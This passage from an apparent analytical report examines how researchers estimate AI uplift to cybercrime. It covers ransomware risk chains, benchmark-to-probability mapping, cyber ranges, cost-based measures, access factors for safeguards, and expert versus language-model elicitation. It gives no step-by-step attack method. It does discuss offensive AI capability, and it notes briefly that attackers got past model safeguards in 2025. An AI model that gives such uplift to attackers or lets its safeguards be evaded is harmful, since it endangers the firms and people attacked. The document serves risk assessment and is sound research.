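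The third estimate uses inconsistent units. Most of the records behind it count successes per affiliate, meaning a customer who rents the ransomware. For example, LockBit had about 190 affiliates and over 2,500 victims in four years, or about three victims per affiliate per year. Elsewhere in the model an affiliate is a whole group, but here Murray and colleagues treat it as one person and multiply by ten to get a figure for the group. If the three or four successes are already for the whole group, the estimate is 35 attempts a year instead of 350. A group of ten may well be busier than the average affiliate, so the true figure could be between 35 and 350, as 200 is.

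The number of groups rests on a similar series of assumptions. Murray and colleagues start with 700 affiliates and assume that 200 of them are groups of the right kind. They then assume that 40% of these groups attack firms of the right size, that 40% of those both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% of those that remain get in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which they round up to ten. Their sources give very different figures for the share that both encrypt and steal. One puts attacks with a second form of extortion at about 41%, while others find data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Some of the gap comes from differing definitions, since thieves do not always encrypt.

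How much a disagreement matters depends on where it enters the equation:

| Input | Value used | Alternative | Annual loss with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 35 | $18 million |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 400 | $208 million |
| Groups that both encrypt and steal | 40% | 83% | $198 million |
| Victims who pay | 30% | 56% | $122 million |

The share of victims who pay, which gets a lot of attention in industry surveys, has the smallest effect here because ransom makes up only a fifth of the harm.

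Murray and colleagues compared the result with an outside figure. Their ten groups contain about 100 people and together collect about $20 million a year in ransom. If all 3,000 people in the trade earned as much per person, the total would be $600 million. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransom payments in 2024, which makes an error of a factor of ten in the ransom income less likely. But the comparison assumes that everyone in the trade earns about the same, and it does not test the recovery costs, which make up the other four-fifths of the loss.

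The evidence for the probabilities of the steps is even thinner. Murray and colleagues warn in their working notes that the source material for Execution, Privilege Escalation and Collection is weak, and their range for Execution runs from 20% to 90%. As a safeguard, an outside expert reviewed each baseline model. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in a model and the reasons given for them. They raised Execution from 50% to 85% and Privilege Escalation from 70% to 90%, and cut Collection from 90% to 25%. The reviewer objected to all three and correctly identified whether each was too high or too low.

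The test had only one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false, and most of the errors were large. A reviewer who notices that 25% should be 90% may still accept 60% where the correct value is 50%, and three errors of that size in the same direction are enough to change the result by a factor of 1.6. For Execution, the reviewer suggested about 60%, which lies between the original value and the false one. That may have been a considered opinion, or seeing the false value may have raised the estimate.

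Even with perfect records, the baseline would be hard to estimate because it describes a world where AI gives attackers no useful help. Murray and colleagues approximate it with data from roughly the two or three years before their 2025 study, when attackers made little use of AI and the models were much weaker. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The approximation was fair for 2025, but nobody can collect new data of this kind now that attackers use AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October add AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems to the catalogue.

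Using newer data as the baseline would understate the uplift from AI. Suppose attackers succeed 6% of the time without AI and 10% of the time with it, and half of them now use it. The recorded success rate is then 8%. An analyst who compares 10% with 8% concludes that AI makes success 1.25 times as likely, when the true figure is 1.67.

Keeping the old baseline also has a drawback, because crime changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, and according to Chainalysis, its affiliates' average ransom fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025. The longer an analyst keeps a pre-AI baseline, the more of the change since then will come from events like this. An analyst could instead measure each new model against the tools attackers already have. That difference is easier to observe, but analysts could then overlook the total effect of many small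 increases.

### Attacks that half succeed

In the model, each step either succeeds or fails, and a single failure ends the attack without harming anyone. Murray and colleagues call this a strong assumption. It keeps the number of estimates manageable, and it is reasonable for some steps, since an intruder either gets into the network or does not.

It is less reasonable for the harm. Of the 2,000 attempts a year, 60% achieve Initial Access, so 1,200 firms have an intruder in their network. The equation includes a loss only for the 128 that suffer the complete attack. Many of the other 1,072 suffer little harm, but some suffer more.

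The model's probabilities imply that about 167 attacks a year would succeed at every step, leaving aside the two that concern stealing data. The criminals would also steal data in 128 of these, and in the other 39 they would encrypt the firm's systems without getting any data out. This assumes that a failed theft does not make encryption harder. At $650,000 each for recovery, those 39 attacks would add about $25 million, or nearly a quarter, to the annual loss. In another 32 attacks, the criminals would steal the data but fail to encrypt the systems. They could still demand money, and Murray and colleagues note that the Cl0p group increasingly relies on theft alone.

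The $650,000 recovery cost comes from a survey that asked firms about their most significant attack, so it is probably too high for a typical one. This bias and the omission work in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

The two-outcome rule can also exaggerate the effect of AI. If AI made data theft certain to succeed and changed nothing else, the number of complete attacks would rise from 128 to 167, and the estimated loss by 31%. But the 39 additional firms were already paying to rebuild their systems. If the analyst includes their recovery costs in the original estimate, and assumes that they paid no ransom before, the loss rises by only 5%.

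Experts may also disagree about what success means. The reviewer who rejected the false figure for Collection said that getting about 60% of the data is often enough for extortion. An expert who defines success as taking all the data would give a lower probability than one who defines it as taking enough for extortion, even if they agreed about what attackers can do.

Giving every step several grades of success would require far more estimates than the data can support. The chain can be improved with fewer estimates by defining success at each step as "enough to continue" and attaching a cost to the most important ways an attack can end early, as in the clinic's event tree. For this model, the first two to add would be encryption without theft and theft without encryption.

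## Turning test results into estimates of attacker uplift

To get from a baseline to the present, an analyst has to estimate the uplift from AI. Murray and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Efficacy uplift means each attempt is more likely to succeed. Volume uplift means attackers make more attempts. Target uplift means attackers can attack larger or better-defended victims.

In the notation of the equation N × A × P × H, efficacy and volume uplift are simple ratios:

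efficacy uplift = P with AI / P without AI

volume uplift = (N × A with AI) / (N × A without AI)

Suppose five gangs each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 10% of the time and do $50,000 of damage per success. AI then brings in a sixth gang, lets each gang make 25 attempts a year and raises the success rate to 12%. Total attempts rise from 100 to 150 a year, so volume uplift is 1.5. Efficacy uplift is 12% / 10%, or 1.2. Yearly harm rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, from $500,000 to $900,000. If AI also raised the damage per success, the analyst would multiply by the ratio of new to old damage too.

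Target uplift has no such formula because it is a change in who gets attacked. If an attack never happens today, the baseline is zero and the ratio is undefined. Murray and colleagues instead compared their paired scenarios. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of groups attacking small companies but barely changed the number attacking large ones. In the infrastructure scenarios, the number of attackers targeting large facilities grew relative to the number targeting small ones, mostly at the highest level of AI capability, but successful attacks on large facilities rose by less than those on small ones. This comparison is a weak test of target uplift because the team estimated each scenario separately, so the models cannot show groups switching from small victims to large ones.

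### From a benchmark score to a probability

Nobody has data that directly connect an AI's abilities to the success rate of real criminals. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmark scores as risk indicators, which are measurable facts about an AI system that serve as indirect evidence for a number in the risk model. Their procedure has four steps.

The team considered 24 cyber benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. It rejected the others, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI for grading. Cybench is the set of hacking exercises mentioned earlier. BountyBench tests whether an AI can detect, exploit or patch real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The team used the detection tasks, which are the hardest. In *BountyBench* (2025), the best scores with up to three attempts were 12.5% for detection, 67.5% for exploitation and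 90% for patching.

The team then assigned one benchmark to each input. In the model of ransomware against small companies, they used BountyBench for the number of groups, the number of attempts and three of the attack steps, including Initial Access. They used Cybench for Lateral Movement, Impact and the damage. Some of these links are weak, and Murray and colleagues concede that the size of a ransom may have little to do with either benchmark.

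**Ranking tasks by difficulty.** Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each task. This is a rough guide to difficulty, since a tedious task can take hours without being hard. BountyBench has no equivalent, so a language model ranked its tasks in four ways. A Borda count then merged the four rankings by giving each task points for its place in each one and adding up the points.

**Modellers can ask experts what would follow if a given task were the hardest the AI could solve.** For example, an expert might estimate how often a criminal group using such an AI would get into a network. Murray and colleagues count a task as solvable if the AI succeeds more than 90% of the time. They assume that it can do every easier task and will usually fail at harder ones. They encourage experts to think about what else such an AI could probably do, and aim for about five levels of difficulty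 per input.

Interpolation can give an estimate for an AI whose result falls between two tasks that already have one. In the ransomware model, the most likely value for the probability of Initial Access is 60% without AI. It is 66% if the AI's hardest BountyBench task is number 14 of 47, and 77% if it is number 47. For an AI that gets as far as number 30, a straight line between the last two estimates gives 66 + (16/33 × 11), or about 71%. But ranks show only the order of the tasks, so the gap in difficulty between numbers 30 and 31 could be larger than the gap between 14 and 30. For the nine cyber models, the team rounded down to the nearest task for which it had an estimate instead of interpolating.

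A real AI does not solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, so it is hard to say which task should count as the hardest it can solve. Murray and colleagues faced this problem with an OpenAI coding agent that detected five BountyBench flaws, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 by difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would take the total past 113, so the team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. The estimates therefore describe an AI with different skills from the one tested, and there is no particular reason for the errors to cancel out.

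Rounding can also affect the estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the 37 Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, or about 20. On a scale with ten levels of difficulty, this score was rounded down to a task that had taken the fastest human team 43 minutes, but on a scale with five levels it was rounded down to an 11-minute task.

### Results for the nine scenarios

Those scores, 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, represented the best AI of October 2025. At that level, the estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, all except espionage and ransomware against large companies. The estimated uplift was largest for phishing by amateurs. AI showed no clear tendency to help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse. The team also estimated risk at a hypothetical "saturated" level, at which AI can solve the hardest sampled tasks on both benchmarks,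 and found that it was higher still. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

The phishing result has the weakest connection to the benchmarks, because neither tests the ability to deceive people. The language models that produced the estimate justified it by citing AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about targets. That is plausible, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda had already noted that phishing reports did not rise noticeably in the year after ChatGPT's release. A higher Cybench score would be little evidence for either view.

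Murray and colleagues publish the inputs for ransomware attacks on small companies, so readers can calculate the uplift by hand. This table multiplies the most likely values, which language models estimated. Steps with no estimated effect stay at their baseline.

| Input | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | Both benchmarks saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
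| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
| Harm per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Annual loss | $104 million | $246 million | $555 million |

With the AI of October 2025, volume uplift is 1.29, efficacy uplift is 1.63 and harm per success rises by a factor of 1.12. Together, these multiply the annual loss by about 2.4. That increase is much smaller than the uncertainty in the annual loss, for which the team's simulation gives a 90% interval of about $9 million to $1.7 billion.

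To see which input contributed most, Murray and colleagues use Shapley values. These divide a total change among its causes by averaging what each cause adds over every order in which they could take effect. When the inputs multiply, the order stops mattering once the analyst takes logarithms, so each input's share depends only on the logarithm of its own increase. For the chance of success in the table, the share is:

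ln 1.63 / (ln 1.20 + ln 1.08 + ln 1.63 + ln 1.12) = 0.49 / 0.86 = 57%

The number of groups accounts for another 21%, harm for 13% and attempts per group for 9%. The team applies the same formula to simulated averages. No single input drives the rise across all nine scenarios. The input that matters most in one scenario may contribute nothing in another, or even fall. Attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. In the language models' estimates, the risk of arrest and a shortage of infrastructure limit it. Shares do not show the size of the change, so 57% of a doubling looks the same on the team's charts as 57% of a 5% rise.

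The team also estimated how much each tactic contributed to the change in the chance of success, and found that five mattered most: Initial Access, Execution, Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement and Impact. This finding is partly a result of the method, because the team saved time by not asking about AI's effect on any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. In the ransomware model, that rule excludes four uncertain steps and leaves exactly those five. The four excluded steps have a combined success rate of 59%, so AI that perfected them would raise the chance of a complete attack by a factor of 1.7, slightly more than the factor of 1.63 estimated for the other five.

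### When AI solves the whole benchmark

An AI system has since effectively reached the saturated level on Cybench. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks it was given, in each of ten trials, and said the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the best AI systems. The team's cautious rule from 2025 would place Mythos Preview one level below the top, but only because it counts untested tasks as failures.

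Murray and colleagues noted in 2025 that BountyBench's leaderboard left out newer AI systems, and there appears to be no published detection score for a recent one. A recent system would probably score far above 12.5%, because Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in real software with little human guidance.

The ransomware model's loss estimate depends more on BountyBench, for which the latest known result is more than a year old, than on Cybench, for which a newer score is available. Raising only the Cybench inputs to the saturated level increases the estimated annual loss from $246 million to $263 million. Raising the BountyBench inputs too brings it to $555 million.

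Saturation also caps the risk estimate, because once an AI can solve every task, any better AI gets the same score and so the same estimated risk. The team could add harder tasks, but it would then need new estimates from the experts, each of whom had to give 50 for this scenario alone. Murray and colleagues had preferred benchmarks to other evidence partly because they expected them to stay useful for longer, but Cybench reached its limit about six months after the October 2025 reference date.

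One harder benchmark, CyberGym, tests whether an AI can reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions. Mythos Preview scored 83% on it, compared with 67% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also reports results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which test whether an AI can turn flaws into working attacks. These benchmarks fit the ransomware steps better than puzzles do, but a score of 83% leaves little room for higher scores on CyberGym.

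### Cyber ranges, trials and incidents

A cyber range is an imitation network in which an attacker must link many steps together to reach a goal. One of the cyber ranges used by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, is called TLO and has 32 steps. According to the blog post *How good is Mythos?*, Mythos Preview was the first AI to complete all 32, in at least one of ten attempts. The post adds that Claude Opus 4.6 had already come very close, so the jump in ability was smaller than the first full completion suggests. Counting the steps completed would have shown this better than recording only a pass or fail.

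A range is useful for a risk model because it tests the whole chain. If an AI completes three attempts in ten, the analyst can estimate P for that network without multiplying nine separate guesses. But the network may be too easy. Anthropic says the ranges used on Mythos Preview had no active defences and little monitoring, and concludes that the AI could attack at least small company networks with weak security. In the ransomware model, defences such as antivirus software and backups are among the main reasons attacks fail. Mythos Preview failed to complete a range that imitated industrial controls. Ranges can saturate too, however. A newer version of Claude Mythos has since cleared all the Institute's attack simulations, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

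An uplift trial gives some people AI and others none, then compares how well they do. It comes closest to measuring efficacy uplift directly, but it is expensive, and its result applies to one AI system that may soon be out of date. The effects are often small compared with the differences between people. A trial would need about 1,000 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in the success rate at one step from 60% to 66%. A realistic trial for espionage is not possible because no laboratory can recruit a hostile state's best hackers.

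Incident reports concern real attackers, so unlike benchmarks they can show whether criminals have adopted AI and for which tasks. But they seldom show what the attackers would have achieved without AI. Murray and colleagues judged the reports too scarce to support the numbers in a model, but expect to add such data as it accumulates.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

Google has more of this information than most. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The figure includes requests such as asking AI to research a target, so it is not a count of completed attacks. The team argues that the main danger is that AI will sharply reduce the cost of work that used to be slow or to need rare skills. They therefore estimate how much AI reduces the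 cost of an attack, not how much it raises the chance of success.

The method begins with a "basket" of seven common types of attack, like the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. The analyst looks for bottlenecks, meaning phases that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources, and tests whether AI can reduce the resources those phases need.

To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry, without AI. For each phase, the experts estimated the days of work and the expenses that a Google specialist of average skill would need. The team converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year. Weaponization, which means preparing the malicious tools, was the most common bottleneck and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance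 accounted for 19%. The averages in dollars are less reliable because one expensive attack can distort them. For the final phase, when attackers carry out their objective, the average was $525,000 with SolarWinds and $16,500 without it.

The team then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, now a very old AI system, 50 unpublished hacking challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including 40% of the tasks about avoiding detection and 6% of those about exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI of that generation mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale. They present the resulting savings as a heatmap of attack types and phases. They give no formula for turning a solve rate into dollars, so that step depends on judgement, as it does in SaferAI's method.

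One example shows how the two measures differ. In the baseline ransomware model, 6.4% of attempts succeed and the average ransom is $165,000, so an attempt brings in about $10,600 on average. Suppose an attempt costs a group $12,000, of which 36% goes on weaponization. The group would expect to lose money, so a rational criminal would not attack. If AI halves the cost of weaponization, an attempt costs about $9,800 and becomes profitable. More groups now have a reason to attack, but efficacy uplift is 1 because each attempt is as likely to succeed as before.

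Suppose instead that AI doesn't lower the cost of an attempt but raises the success rate to 8%. An attempt then brings in $13,200 on average and is again profitable, but an analyst who measured only the cost per attempt would see no change. An analyst who knows both cost and revenue can calculate the profit, which matters more to a criminal than either figure but is less useful for predicting what a spy agency will do.

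A phase's share of an attack's total cost also limits how much AI can save in that phase. If weaponization became free, the average attack in the Google sample would cost 36% less, and a fixed budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attempts. A collapse in cost would require savings in several phases.

Cost is a more practical way to compare AI systems now that their scores are bunching together. On Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which tests how well AI finds and patches security flaws, the top nine systems on 5 November scored between 75% and 80%, but cost between $0.05 and $5.11 per test to run. For an attacker scanning thousands of targets, a hundredfold difference in price could matter more than five percentage points of accuracy.

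Murray and colleagues prefer probability to cost because it can also reveal bottlenecks and may apply to more kinds of risk. That seems right for loss of control, where there may be no attacker with a budget. For cybercrime, it is better to use both, with cost as evidence for N and A and test results as evidence for P.

### Whether attackers can use the AI

All the figures for the nine scenarios assume that attackers have full use of the AI. In practice, its developer may restrict who can use it or add safeguards that block harmful requests. Murray and colleagues suggest an access factor, the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted use, but they left it out of their calculations, which is the same as setting it to 1. Reports from 2025 indicated that determined attackers could still get past the safeguards on the best AI systems.

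The access factor, g, should apply only to the harm that AI adds, because criminals without AI will carry on as before:

expected harm = baseline + g × (harm with AI − baseline)

For ransomware against small companies, the baseline loss is $104 million and the loss with the AI of October 2025 is $246 million. If only half the attackers can use the AI, the expected loss is $175 million, and the uplift falls from 2.4 times the baseline to 1.7 times. Multiplying the whole $246 million by one half would give $123 million, which is too low because it assumes that attackers without the AI cause no losses. Under that assumption, the expected loss with perfect safeguards would be zero.

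Using a single value of g means assuming that the attackers who get access are typical of the rest. They may be more skilled, in which case they would also do more damage than average without AI. A company's safeguards also prevent less harm if attackers can switch to another company's AI. If attackers could cause $200 million of harm with the next best system, perfect safeguards on the company's own system would prevent only $46 million.

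The access factor, g, also accounts for the gap between the date an AI reaches a level of capability and the date criminals do. Mythos Preview scored 100% on its Cybench tasks in April 2026, but Anthropic had limited the model to vetted partners because of its cyber abilities, so g was presumably close to zero for ordinary criminals.

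## Getting probabilities from experts, forecasters and language models

Every uplift figure for the nine scenarios depends on someone's judgement of what criminals could do with a given AI. An elicited probability is such a judgement expressed as a number, which gives a person's degree of belief in answer to a precisely worded question. In the ransomware model, for example, one question is how often criminals with a given AI would get into a company's network.

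Suppose an expert estimates that an attempt has a 66% chance of success, with a range from 50% to 80%. The 66% is an average over skilled and unskilled attackers and over strong and weak defences. The range is the expert's uncertainty about that average, not the difference between good and bad attackers, though an expert could easily confuse the two.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, distinguish such an estimate from a forecast. Forecasters can check an election prediction on a known date, but nobody can observe the average success rate of a hypothetical group with a hypothetical AI, and a single break-in would be consistent with almost any rate. Because analysts can't mark the experts' answers right or wrong, they have to rely on a careful procedure and indirect checks.

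### The IDEA protocol

Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. It is a variant of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts revise their estimates over several rounds after reading an anonymous summary of everyone's answers. IDEA has four stages:

1. Each expert reads the risk model and the background evidence, makes a first estimate alone and writes down the reasons.
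2. The organisers show the group where its members disagree most, and the experts question one another's reasons.
3. Each expert makes a second estimate alone, which may be the same as the first.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

The discussion is there to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. The experts do not have to agree at the end of it.

Under IDEA, an expert gives four numbers for each estimate, which are the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the true value lies in the range. Choosing the range before stating a confidence in it is meant to reduce overconfidence, since experts asked for a 90% range may well make it too narrow.

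The organisers then have to put the ranges on a common scale. Suppose one expert gives a best guess of 50% and a range of 40% to 60%, with 60% confidence. A bell-shaped curve that fits those answers has a 90% range of about 30% to 70%. A colleague who gives the same 40% to 60% range with 90% confidence is expressing much more certainty. Murray and colleagues fit each expert's answers with a beta distribution, a curve that can be lopsided and stays between 0% and 100%.

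### A pilot with one attack step

A small pilot in March 2025 was the first to use this procedure to turn an AI benchmark into a risk estimate. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) looked at a criminal group that sends targeted emails to staff at a very large American company. They asked about only one step of the attack, the chance that the group succeeds in creating and deploying malware. Professional forecasters had put this at 25% without AI. The experts then estimated it for five levels of AI capability, each defined by the hardest Cybench task the AI could solve. The fastest human teams had taken 7 minutes to solve the easiest of the five tasks and five and a half hours to solve the hardest.

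The organisers invited 20 experts and 11 accepted. Two of those could not attend and two left halfway through. The organisers then excluded two more, who had misread the question. The rest worked online in two separate groups for two hours. They had 15 minutes per task: seven and a half to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

The experts put the chance of success at 30% to 35% with the AI available at the time, and at 40% to 65% with an AI that could solve the hardest tasks. The second range is wide mainly because the two groups of experts disagreed. For the hardest task, the three experts in group A gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in group B both gave 38%. The average is 58%, but every expert's estimate was more than ten points away from it.

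Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that hacking puzzles are tidier and more isolated than real malware development, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. The groups disagreed about what the benchmark measures, so a higher score on it would not settle the disagreement.

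Murray and colleagues suggest that group B's figures could serve as a cautious lower bound. But those figures come from only two people, who had spent two hours talking to each other, so they are weak support for a bound. The discussions also moved people's estimates closer together. For the second-hardest task, group A's answers were 40%, 55% and 60% before the discussion and 55%, 60% and 60% after it. Five estimates produced this way may contain little more information than two.

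The organisers also report other faults in the pilot. Participants asked what defences the company had, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. Some felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

### Three ways to combine two answers

The organisers still have to turn answers as far apart as 75% and 38% into an input for a risk model. They could average the two, which gives 56.5%.

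They could also average the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which are 3 for the first expert and 0.61 for the second. The usual average for odds is the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. This gives odds of 1.36, or a probability of 1.36 / 2.36 = 57.6%.

They could also keep the experts' answers separate, as SaferAI's simulation does. Each run picks one expert at random and draws every value from that expert's distributions. If each distribution has a mean equal to that expert's best guess, the mean across runs for one step is again 56.5%, but almost none of the individual runs may be close to it.

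With one step, the choice makes little difference. It matters more when an attack has three steps and each expert gives the same answer for all of them:

| Method | One step | Three steps in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 56.5% | 18.0% |
| Average the odds | 57.6% | 19.1% |
| Sample from each expert | 56.5% | 23.8% |

Sampling gives the highest figure because half the runs use 75% for all three steps, which gives 42%, and the other half use 38%, which gives 5.5%. An expert who thinks AI is useful at one step will often think so at the next, and averaging first loses that pattern. When experts picture opposite kinds of attack, as in the earlier example of the careful and crude emails, sampling lowers the estimate instead.

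The first two methods diverge when an event is rare. If one expert says 1% and another says 20%, the average probability is 10.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 4.8%. Averaging probabilities makes sense if one expert is probably right and nobody knows which, because there is then an even chance that the risk is 20%. Averaging odds makes more sense if both have read the same evidence imperfectly. For rare disasters, the first assumption seems safer.

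Murray and colleagues give every expert the same weight. They asked the experts test questions with known answers, but only for practice, and did not give more weight to those who did well. Equal weighting lets one person dominate an average. If eight experts expect an annual loss of $200 million and a ninth expects $5 billion, the average is $733 million, while the median is $200 million.

### Nine experts on the ransomware model

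For the full model of ransomware against small companies, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Skilled forecasters led the discussion between the two rounds.

The team had no right answers to compare against, so they checked whether each expert's uncertainty was reasonable, on the assumption that an expert who is far from the rest of the group should generally be less sure. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. A value of 1 would mean that the expert's ranges always widened with that distance, and 0 would mean no relationship. The results ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they were far from the average as when they were close to it. This could reflect overconfidence, but the measure only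 compares experts with one another, and an expert who knows a fact that the others lack is right to be both confident and far from the average.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. As the benchmark tasks got harder, the spread of estimates widened for quantities but not for probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. The disagreement about quantities still matters, because a tenfold disagreement about the number of groups leads to a tenfold disagreement about the annual loss. Extra elicitation effort should therefore go to quantities first.

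A few answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave identical estimates for every task linked to one input. An organiser who spots such an answer can ask whether the expert meant it. If nobody asks, the simulation still uses the answer in a ninth of its runs.

The baseline had less scrutiny than the uplift, since only one expert reviewed each model. The evidence that one reviewer is enough comes from the test described earlier, in which a reviewer objected to all three of the false estimates among twelve. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned. However, the reviewer called the false estimate for Execution "probably a little high" and said much the same of Privilege Escalation. The reviewer clearly disagreed only with the false estimate for Collection. A reviewer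 who notices false estimates half the time would still catch all three in one test out of eight. The team also published only the comments on those three steps, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the nine genuine estimates the reviewer also found a little high.

### Language models in place of experts

A conventional three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz. A 1990 study of five American nuclear plants needed several hundred experts over several years. SaferAI's nine models require thousands of estimates. Murray and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce estimates for the eight models that the human experts did not cover.

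The team gave the model five personas with different backgrounds in cybersecurity. One was a "Red Team Operator" who leads simulated attacks on large companies and cares about stealth. For each estimate, the team prompted the model to work out what solving the benchmark task implies about an AI's wider abilities, set a minimum and a maximum, weigh the arguments, settle on a figure and then consider whether it makes sense. The team also told the model in the prompts that it had been overconfident in the past. They used one round, because a second did not noticeably improve the estimates. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

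The team ran the same procedure on the ransomware model to compare the language model's estimates with those of the nine humans. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the estimates of total uplift sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

Several smaller differences can combine to produce a gap of that size. The number of groups, the number of attempts and the harm per attack are multiplied together, so if the language model's figure for each is 54% lower than the humans', its total is about a tenth of theirs. Small differences in probabilities also compound. If the model's probability for each of five steps is 6% lower, its probability of a complete attack is 27% lower.

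Nobody knows which set of estimates is closer to the truth. The language model wrote that solving hacking puzzles might be weak evidence about real attacks, which was also group B's view in the pilot. Murray and colleagues accept that the model's totals may be systematically too low. However, a few very large values pull the human average above the middle half of the humans' own distribution. The uplift of 2.4 calculated earlier for this scenario used the language model's estimates, and the human experts' estimates would have made it much higher.

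The five personas also agreed with one another more than the nine humans did. This agreement might be genuine, but the same language model produced all five personas' estimates, so they are not independent. The personas' estimates sometimes fell when the benchmark task got harder. They should not have, because the prompt specified that the AI could solve all the easier tasks as well. The humans' estimates rose more steadily, but the humans had seen all the tasks at once, which may have led them to give rising numbers.

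### Why the risk seemed to fall in two scenarios

These habits help to explain why the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk from espionage and from ransomware against large companies, an odd result for which Murray and colleagues found two causes.

The language model's reasoning was that AI tools of that generation would slow down or mislead highly skilled attackers. In the espionage model, this slightly lowered several inputs, and the reductions compounded. In the ransomware model, it lowered the size of the ransom. The argument is not absurd, but the language model's output also said that elite hackers could mostly avoid the problem, and they could stop using a tool that got in their way.

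The other cause is statistical. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a long tail of high values, and the language model tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. The average can then fall even when the best guess rises. In the small-company model, the baseline number of groups is between 1 and 40 and most likely 10, which gives an average of about 13.5 by the rule of thumb used earlier. Suppose a language model raises the most likely number to 11 to account for AI but gives a range of only 8 to 14. The average falls by 19%, to 11, even though the best guess has risen by 10%. If the estimates for the number of attempts and the harm per attack change in the same way, the estimated loss falls by nearly half.

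The same effect lowered individual inputs in the models of data breaches, access brokers and denial of service, but larger increases in other inputs hid it. The estimated uplift in those three scenarios is therefore probably too low as well. An analyst could avoid the problem by asking for a multiplier, such as "how many times more groups?", and applying it to the whole baseline distribution, so that the baseline's tail carries over.

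### Tests with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz looked for questions that resemble risk estimates but have known answers. They hid one published score from a cyber benchmark, gave a panel of five personas the remaining scores and asked for the missing one. They repeated this for every score on BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym. Fritz also worked on the nine cyber models, so the study is not fully independent of them.

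When GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 played the personas, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other scores. Two of the three openly available models tested did about as well. The panels became much less accurate when the researchers removed the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks. This shows that the estimates depend on evidence, but also that the panels relied heavily on what they already knew about the named systems. Risk models often have to cover systems too new for anyone to know much about. On CyberGym, the errors were largest when the hidden system was better than all those the panel had seen, which is the situation an analyst usually faces when assessing the next AI.

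The stated ranges did worse than the best guesses. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Using them as 90% ranges in a simulation would make the result look far too certain.

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated both of SaferAI's human studies with language models. The model panels agreed with the humans on most questions, and in the cyber studies the largest gaps were again in open-ended counts. Lorenz and Fritz traced one persistent gap in the ransomware study to a question that did not make clear what the experts should take as given. When they reworded it, the language models gave consistent estimates. Some apparent disagreement between humans and models may therefore come from different readings of the question. Rerunning a panel to check this is easy with language models but almost impossible with nine busy professionals.

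### Whom to ask

Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their 2026 workshop rated human domain experts as the most valid source of probabilities. However, people who understand both the attack and the AI are hard to find. Large panels are possible for broader questions. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues took 272 experts through three rounds of rating 24 AI risks in late 2025. But ratings of whole categories of risk don't give modellers the success rate of one step in a ransomware attack.

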